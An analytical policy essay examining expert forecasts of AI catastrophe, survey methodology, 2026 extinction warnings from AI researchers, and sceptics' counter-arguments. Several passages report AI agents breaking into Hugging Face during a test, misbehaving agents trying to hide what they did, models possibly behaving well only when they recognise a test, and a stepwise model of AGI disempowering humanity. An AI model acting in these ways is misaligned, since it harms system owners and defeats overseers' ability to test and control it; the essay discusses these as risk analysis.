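AI has already produced some small warnings. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress demanded urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Two months later, the United States and China agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, though the attack may have had little to do with it. States can make such arrangements quickly. But the first serious accident might be a large one, and a small one may teach officials the wrong lesson.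 They can conclude from a contained break-in that containment works, and a cyberattack gives them little reason to improve safeguards against engineered pathogens.

### What has to start early

Whether a task can wait depends on whether states would regret doing it if AI progress stalled, and on how quickly they could do it after a warning. Training people to test models, sharing incident reports and preparing for large cyberattacks or disease outbreaks would be useful at almost any pace of progress. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such measures "no regret" investments and notes that states have to develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. Research on verification is less certain to be useful, since states may never sign an agreement that uses it. But it is fairly cheap, and emergency funding could not guarantee scientific results by a given date.

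Limits on training and halts to development, by contrast, can wait for a trigger, because they would be costly if AI turned out to be slow or harmless, and governments can impose them quickly within their own borders. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models in a single evening. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The second threshold may be close, if Anthropic's 26% in August is a rough guide.

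Rivals need to negotiate now over when the restrictions would apply and how each side would check them. They are unlikely to settle that in the weeks after an alarm, when each suspects the other of using the talks to get ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it would not be ready by then, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. Few single measures meet both conditions, so states would have to work on two schedules. They could have incident channels and emergency procedures working within a year while they start on inspection, which may take until the 2040s.

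## What experts estimate

How much states should spend preparing for AI disasters depends partly on how likely those disasters are. Researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds, so they ask experts for their judgement.

The most recent probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel and from Saeri and colleagues, who consulted specialists in AI risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for University College London (UCL) about their attitudes instead of probabilities. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report what foreign policy experts told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

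Many of the figures in public debate still come from two older studies. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters and experts debated and revised their forecasts. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

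| Study | Who answered, and when | Question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
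| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk, September–November 2025 | Catastrophic harm, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers, June–July 2024 | Do benefits outweigh risks? No threshold | None | 54% more benefits, 33% equal, 9% more risks |
| Brandt and Segal | 350 foreign policy experts, published 2026 | How will the world govern AI? No harm threshold | 2035 | Over 80% expect fragmented governance |
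| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | None | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |

The probabilities in the table run from 0.38% to 70%, partly because they refer to very different amounts of harm.

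### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

If the smaller kind of disaster happens at all, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Combined with the median expert's 62% chance that it happens, these figures imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

Not every such event would be an AI security threat. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If a faulty AI system shut down a power grid during a cold spell, 50 people could die without anyone misusing the system or losing the ability to switch it off. The 62% estimate is therefore too high for security threats alone, though the published figures don't show by how much.

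The panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress when asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get a single estimate from this table, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. If we ignore everything between the two scenarios, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets about 2.8% by 2100, and someone who gives it a 90% chance gets about 9.2%. Both accept every figure in the table, but their estimates differ by a factor of about three because they disagree about the speed of AI development.

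The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. The forecasters thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition, and a slowdown wouldn't necessarily change either.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared AI with other possible causes of a disaster on this scale. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

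Saeri and colleagues obtained much higher figures for the next few years. They ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. A disaster that kills over a million people or costs more than $100 billion would also meet LEAP's lower threshold, so it can't be more likely than an event that meets that threshold. Yet the Delphi panel gave a single risk a higher chance of causing such a disaster by 2030 than LEAP's experts implicitly gave to all AI-driven events by 2031.

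This is partly because the Delphi study also counted civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy and privacy, which need not kill anyone. It also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, and the study acknowledges that they may be especially worried about those risks.

The panel never estimated the total probability of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high one from their results. If each of the 18 risks above 10% had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the risks overlap heavily, and a race between companies makes several of them worse. If every catastrophe involved dangerous capabilities, the total would be only 21.5%.

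The 18 risks also depend on a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In another scenario, with pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. Two of the five (environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment) are not security threats.

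That drop is encouraging for advocates of planning, since the experts evidently think ordinary measures would help a lot. But the study didn't specify the measures. One expert may have pictured better security at AI companies and another an international inspectorate, so a government can't use the drop to decide which measures to fund.

### What a label can hide

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under that assumption, 68% thought a good outcome for humanity was more likely than a bad one. But 48% of these optimists, about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

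Most of the AI researchers surveyed are optimistic, but most (58%) also see at least a 5% chance of something like human extinction. Both can be true because an "optimist" here is only someone who thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. By that standard, someone who gives a plane a 90% chance of landing safely is an optimist about the flight, but she would be foolish to board it. The label "pessimist" is just as incomplete, since 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

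The UCL survey has the same problem. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of its respondents saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought them roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. O'Donovan and colleagues add the first two groups and report that 87% think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. They could as accurately have added the last two and reported that 42% don't think the benefits are greater. Neither total measures how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. A researcher who expects AI to cure most cancers could answer "more benefits" while believing there is a 10% chance that it kills a million people.

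The answers are also old. The researchers gave them in the summer of 2024, more than two years before AI agents broke into a hardened test network without human help. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had not yet arrived.

In the survey's best-known result, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their biggest worry about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that "AI safety" gives to speculative, long-term dangers. The result shows that extinction isn't the main worry of most AI researchers. But because the question allowed only one answer, a researcher could name cyberattacks and still put the chance of extinction at 20%.

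Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the replies, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group wrote about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some replies were in several categories. The most common worry, at 10.6%, was malicious use, which can include the cyberattacks and weapons that concern governments. The 3% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers worry about AI security threats.

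One group can be more pessimistic about AI than another overall but less worried about a particular disaster. In a 2023 British survey that O'Donovan and colleagues use for comparison, 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, about three times the share among researchers. Yet members of the public surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of the harm event at only 35%, while experts put it at 62%. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, but claims that the public is "more worried about AI than the experts" should specify which worry they mean.

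We also can't infer what someone wants done about AI from the probability they assign to disaster. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2023, many AI researchers therefore saw a real chance of catastrophe and wanted more work on preventing it, but did not want AI to slow down.

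The CFR survey gives no probability of catastrophe. Brandt and Segal report that more than 70% of respondents called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. A respondent could give that answer and still think an accident improbable, if she thought governments were even less likely to act without one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, is more useful on whether a global plan is feasible, which foreign policy experts know more about than computer scientists do. Only 5% of respondents expected national institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace with AI. Respondents saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules. Time may be short, since most expected systems resembling AGI within a few years.

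### How wording and averaging change the answer

AI Impacts asked random groups of researchers differently worded questions, so readers can see how much the wording matters. One group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome.

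Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second question should have produced the same answer or a lower one. Instead, 51% of the second group gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the first, and the median rose from 5% to 10%. Chance could explain the small gap between 47% and 51%. Naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine and so make it seem more probable. The doubled median makes the difference look larger than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and moving a few of them from 5% to 10% can move the median too.

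Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 nevertheless reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Machines taking permanent control of the world but leaving everyone alive would count as a disaster in the AI Impacts survey but not in the 2022 tournament, which asked about extinction alone. This narrower question partly explains the tournament's lower figures.

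Wording has a still larger effect on forecasts of when AI will match people. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The format of the question also mattered. Researchers put the date 17 years away when they had to name the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing every task, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

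People without training in probability are even easier to sway. As part of the tournament project, researchers asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. The median answer was 5% with one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million with another that gave examples of the odds of rare events. This effect is called anchoring, where people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. AI researchers may be less susceptible because they work with numbers, but most have never had to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. Someone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may write 5% because it is a familiar small number.

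The choice of average also matters. On the first AI Impacts extinction question, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. If nine people say 5% and a tenth person says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%, a figure nobody in the group gave.

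LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, so comparing their headline figures exaggerates the disagreement. If the Delphi answers were as lopsided as the answers to that AI Impacts question, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%.

The median can stay the same while opinions change, though. In AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Between those two surveys, ChatGPT came out and researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by 13 years.

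### Who agrees to answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey. If 38% of those who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on what those who didn't answer think.

Grace and colleagues did much to narrow that range. They paid participants, gave few hints about the subject in the invitation, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so people with a long-standing interest in the subject didn't dominate the survey. However, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. None of these checks can measure the opinions of people who didn't reply.

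Scientific American reported why some invited researchers didn't answer the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective and that respondents had to assume for some of them that superhuman machines would be built. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction left out how it would happen.

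Seniority had little effect on the estimates, so Mitchell's worry doesn't matter much. Dietterich's refusal is more troubling, because the results will be too pessimistic if researchers who think the risk is tiny are more likely to find the questions silly and close the survey. Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that campaign about existential risk. Grace replied that she has written in detail about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that it is worth finding out whether most researchers consider extinction a concern.

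UCL's survey was larger but got answers from a smaller share of the people it approached. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4,260 usable responses amount to 4.3% of the 99,516 invitations. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is a better guide to opinion in academic AI research than inside the companies that build frontier models.

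The Delphi study's design favored people who were concerned about AI risk. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and few people who dismiss AI risk spend two years working on it. Some participants volunteered through a public form. The researchers also invited 826 people by email, either directly or after a colleague nominated them, and 20% of those invited completed the survey. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so some of the 24 risks were rated by as few as 34 people.

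An event at Harvard on March 11, 2026, shows how much self-selection can affect estimates. Nate Soares, the MIRI president who had found *Pacing the Frontier* too soft, gave a talk based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience answered a version of AI Impacts' extinction question before and after. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median was about 50% before the talk, ten times the figure for AI researchers, and about 70% after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions.

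Much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk with that title. But the questions also differed. People answering the Harvard version had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes the government action that some LEAP forecasters were counting on. They also had to choose from seven ranges instead of entering their own number. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%.

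The effect of the audience is easier to see on a separate question, worded the same way in several surveys, about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Advances in AI between the surveys can't explain why the undergraduates agreed less often than voters had a year earlier.

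The talk most affected people who knew little about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts are harder to persuade, but the newcomers' answers suggest that an estimate from someone who has only just encountered the arguments may not last.

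### The warnings of September 2026

Some of the most alarming estimates come from people who volunteered them outside any survey. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about four months. He wrote in a post that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within days.

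Several colleagues and rivals agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

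Hubinger's estimate is far above the survey medians. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gives the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 at most half the chance that Hubinger gives human extinction within ten years.

These warnings are testimony, and we can't infer from them what share of AI company staff agree. An employee who thinks the risk is one in a thousand has little reason to announce it, and a post saying so would be unlikely to reach 150 million people. *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatories at a later count, also records only the people who chose to sign.

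Testimony does show that some people who understand the technology take extinction seriously. Coxon's is harder than most to dismiss as marketing. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher company valuation. That makes him more likely to be sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior AI developers tend to be more concerned. If true, this would matter because senior staff see the strongest unreleased models. But it is one employee's impression, and seniority made little difference among the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Both could be right, since leading a team at Anthropic and having a long publication record are different kinds of seniority.

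A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Government officials may have intelligence that researchers lack, but the phrase contains neither an estimate nor a reason for a lower one. It is also one person's view, so we can't infer from it what most defence officials think, just as we can't infer from Hubinger's post what most of his colleagues think. Finding out how common Hubinger's estimate is at Anthropic would require an anonymous survey of the whole staff, including people who have never posted about the subject.

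## The arguments of the more optimistic experts

Many experts who worry less about AI have arguments for their view, though "doom loop" is not one. Their arguments challenge different premises of the case for planning, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out one optimistic position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that society will absorb it over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

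A laboratory can improve a model in months, but companies then have to build products on it, and their customers have to reorganise their work. Electric generators were widespread for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and with reason. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

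If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have decades to adapt, which undermines premise 3, that states can't count on enough warning. Their view has held up fairly well for jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson, who answered their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), is much more worried than they are about AI's dangers. But he agrees with them about the labour market, because American growth was ordinary and unemployment was below 5%, according to their reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

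Attackers, however, can use AI without waiting for anyone to redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Their 2025 essay also traced AI's risks mainly to its deployment, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In September 2026, they admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Slow adoption is therefore little reassurance about security threats, since a model can do harm before anyone has adopted it.

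Automated AI research is another difficulty. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. *AI is not normal technology* objects that impacts may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected papers written by frontier agents in tests of open-ended AI research. That suggests agents could not yet do whole projects alone, but AI can speed up research long before it replaces researchers.

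Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt premise 5, that a workable plan is possible, if the plan relies on keeping powerful AI from most people. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because a defence that relies on one barrier fails when the barrier does. This objection is strong against permanent restrictions but weaker against temporary ones, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

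But resilience has to be built, and in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor called the US government's record on it underwhelming. In November, Kapoor and colleagues still described resilience as the most neglected defence. An optimistic forecast that assumes strong resilience therefore depends on a policy that governments have mostly not adopted.

The 2025 essay also challenges premise 2, that states need to act together. It argues that accidents with civilian AI mostly hurt the country that allowed them, so governments have little reason to neglect safety to compete with each other. It compares AI accidents with accidents at nuclear power stations, not with nuclear weapons. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe, and AI agents can reach computers in another country far more easily than fallout can cross a border.

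### Whether current methods can produce dangerous AI

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, but *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His technical argument, as summarised in *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (Unsupervised Learning, 2026), is that large language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or represent the physical world. If these models can't overcome those limits, the most frightening scenarios no longer support premise 1, and states have more time than premise 3 implies.

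LeCun supports this with a calculation given in a Chinese report, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly words, at about three bytes each. The total is 60 to 90 terabytes, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun puts the flow of data through the optic nerve at 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

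The calculation compares amounts of data, which are a poor guide to how much anyone learns. An hour spent looking at a nursery wall counts for as many bytes as an hour spent watching people cook. Developers also now train their best models on images as well as text, and have them practise tasks by trial and error.

Even if LeCun is right about human-level AI, a system can be dangerous without reaching that level. It doesn't need to know how a cup falls off a table to break into a computer network. In Seoul on October 12, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those are large exceptions, since cyberattacks and much of AI research consist of writing software.

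His criticism of language models can even be a reason for concern. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". Companies already let language models act on real computer systems.

LeCun calls the incidents of 2026 "totally preventable" and blames test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, agrees that the main problem was bad engineering. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he points out that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. LeCun and Jordan are probably right about the Hugging Face break-in, since Kapoor and Narayanan also think known methods would have prevented it. But those methods don't protect anyone from a company that fails to use them, and Kapoor and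 Narayanan add that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem.

LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear. In the cyber tests of 2026, AI systems moved from weakly defended networks to hardened ones in less than eight months. People can notice progress at that pace, but most parliaments take longer to pass laws.

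Narayanan and Kapoor make a more cautious version of the case. They call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They say the same of the asteroid 2024 YR4, because more measurements could settle whether it would hit Earth. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving such risks low priority. The response to the asteroid supports this objection, since the UN and astronomers acted before anyone knew whether it would hit.

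### Defenders use AI too

A software flaw is useful to whoever finds it first, and defenders have some advantages in the search. They know their own systems, can check a program before releasing it, and can fix what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that tools far better than people at finding flaws, such as fuzzers, have been free for years. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers became mainly a tool for defence, although criminals could use them too.

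If AI follows the same pattern, premise 1 is weaker for cyberattacks than tests of models' ability to attack suggest. Restricting AI could even weaken security by taking it away from defenders while determined attackers train their own models.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage.

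Finding a flaw also protects nobody until people install the fix. Suppose a hospital installs an update 45 days after its release, and criminals need 30 days to work out from the update how to attack machines that lack it. The criminals then have 15 days to attack. If AI cuts their 30 days to one, they have 44 days, no matter how quickly the software maker wrote the fix. Although slow adoption of AI gives workers time to adjust, slow installation of security updates helps attackers.

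Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. For months attacks didn't rise in line with the number of flaws discovered, roughly as optimists would have predicted, but by November AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Kapoor and Narayanan had already written in September that AI agents might shift the advantage to attackers, and that the evidence justified urgent action. Banks and large technology companies can probably keep up, but schools, hospitals and small government agencies, many of which have weak defences now, probably can't without help.

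The argument works less well for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and produce. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to stop attackers earlier, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These are good measures against any attacker, with or without AI. But if only some countries screen orders, an attacker can buy from a supplier in a country that doesn't.

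### How many things have to go wrong

A catastrophe may require many things to go wrong in turn. If it requires six steps, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.6^6, or about 4.7%. Someone can therefore think each step is more likely than not and still think the catastrophe is improbable. This is an objection to premise 1. It is also a useful check on vivid stories, which tend to seem more probable as they gain detail.

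*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, takes the argument further. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about each of six steps from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe caused by an AGI out of human control.

| Step, if the earlier ones happen | All 42 | The 14 who called themselves experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
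| AGI with the right goals is much harder to build than attractive AGI with the wrong ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |

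The essay argues that 18.7% is misleading because it ignores how unsure people are about each step. Suppose there are six steps, and we think each is equally likely to have a 100% or a 20% chance of happening. Each step then has an average chance of 60%, and the average chance of catastrophe is 4.7%. But there is a 66% chance that three or more of the steps are the unlikely kind, in which case the risk is 0.8% or less. The average is higher because it includes a few very dangerous possibilities, though most are fairly safe.

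The author applied this to the survey by running thousands of simulations, each combining randomly chosen answers to the six questions. More than half gave a risk below 3%, and the essay's best single estimate is 1.6%.

That estimate is a geometric mean of odds, a kind of average that gives very low values a lot of influence. The ordinary average of the same simulations is nearly 10%. The difference matters to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%, the government's overall risk is 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds is 1.6%.

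The steps may also be correlated. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, makes all six steps in the example either certain or 20% likely, with equal probability. Each step still has an average chance of 60%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 50% instead of 4.7%. Randomly mixing respondents' answers hides this kind of link, because it can combine one person's optimism about control with another's pessimism about incentives. The respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the product of their average estimates for the steps.

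Several routes can also lead to the same harm. If three independent routes each have a 4.7% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 13%. The survey covers only one route and leaves out deliberate misuse. By the respondents' average figures, there is a 27% chance that the first two steps happen and somebody then gives the AGI a catastrophic task. The calculation counts this outcome as avoiding the danger it measures, although the outcome may lead to a different danger.

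By 2026, companies had given AI agents live internet access, which makes it harder to doubt that powerful systems will get opportunities to do damage. If two of the six steps, each given a 60% probability, become certain, the chance of catastrophe rises from 4.7% to 13%. But no incident so far comes close to testing whether an AI could disempower all of humanity, and the self-described experts differed most from the full group on that step.

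### Whether warnings will bring a response

AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail catastrophically, and people will react. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a robot sent to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with an important decision. If AI in general works like this, states can safely wait for a warning, contrary to premise 3.

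The events of 2026 partly support this. Kapoor and Narayanan note that misbehaving agents were discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a writer who had read about AI risk for years says they doubted, until the Hugging Face break-in, that serious loss of control was plausible within a few years.

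But people will tend to catch the clumsy agents, so these incidents can't rule out stealthier ones. Warnings will also be less reliable if models learn to behave well when they recognise a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, partly because developers can examine a model's internal workings. They may be right, but British government testers reported in December that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

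People can also disagree about what a warning means. Many AI safety researchers saw the Hugging Face break-in as a failure to give AI the right goals, while many security professionals saw it as a company's failure to take basic precautions. LeCun had "zero concerns" about it. People who blame the AI's goals may want to slow development, while those who blame the company may want only better security. A government that receives both kinds of advice may not act on either.

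*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that most of the public and most public institutions have taken in few of the warnings so far. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimists, but they were nearly as critical of the US government in May 2026. They found no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks, which is a better sign, but inspections would be much harder to agree on.

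### Present harms and private interests

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Grossman (2026) writes in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI's problems are multiplying, but none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the language of superintelligence distorts people's understanding of AI, misdirects public concern and derails policy. This objection is relevant to premise 4, that planning is worth the resources it takes, because the time politicians spend on an AI treaty is time they can't spend addressing surveillance or biased software.

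How serious that drawback is depends on whether concern about one danger reduces concern about another. In 2023, a famous open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The next year, American state legislatures introduced 700 bills about AI, according to *AI as Normal Technology*. The alarm evidently didn't exhaust lawmakers' interest in AI, though it may have changed what they chose to regulate.

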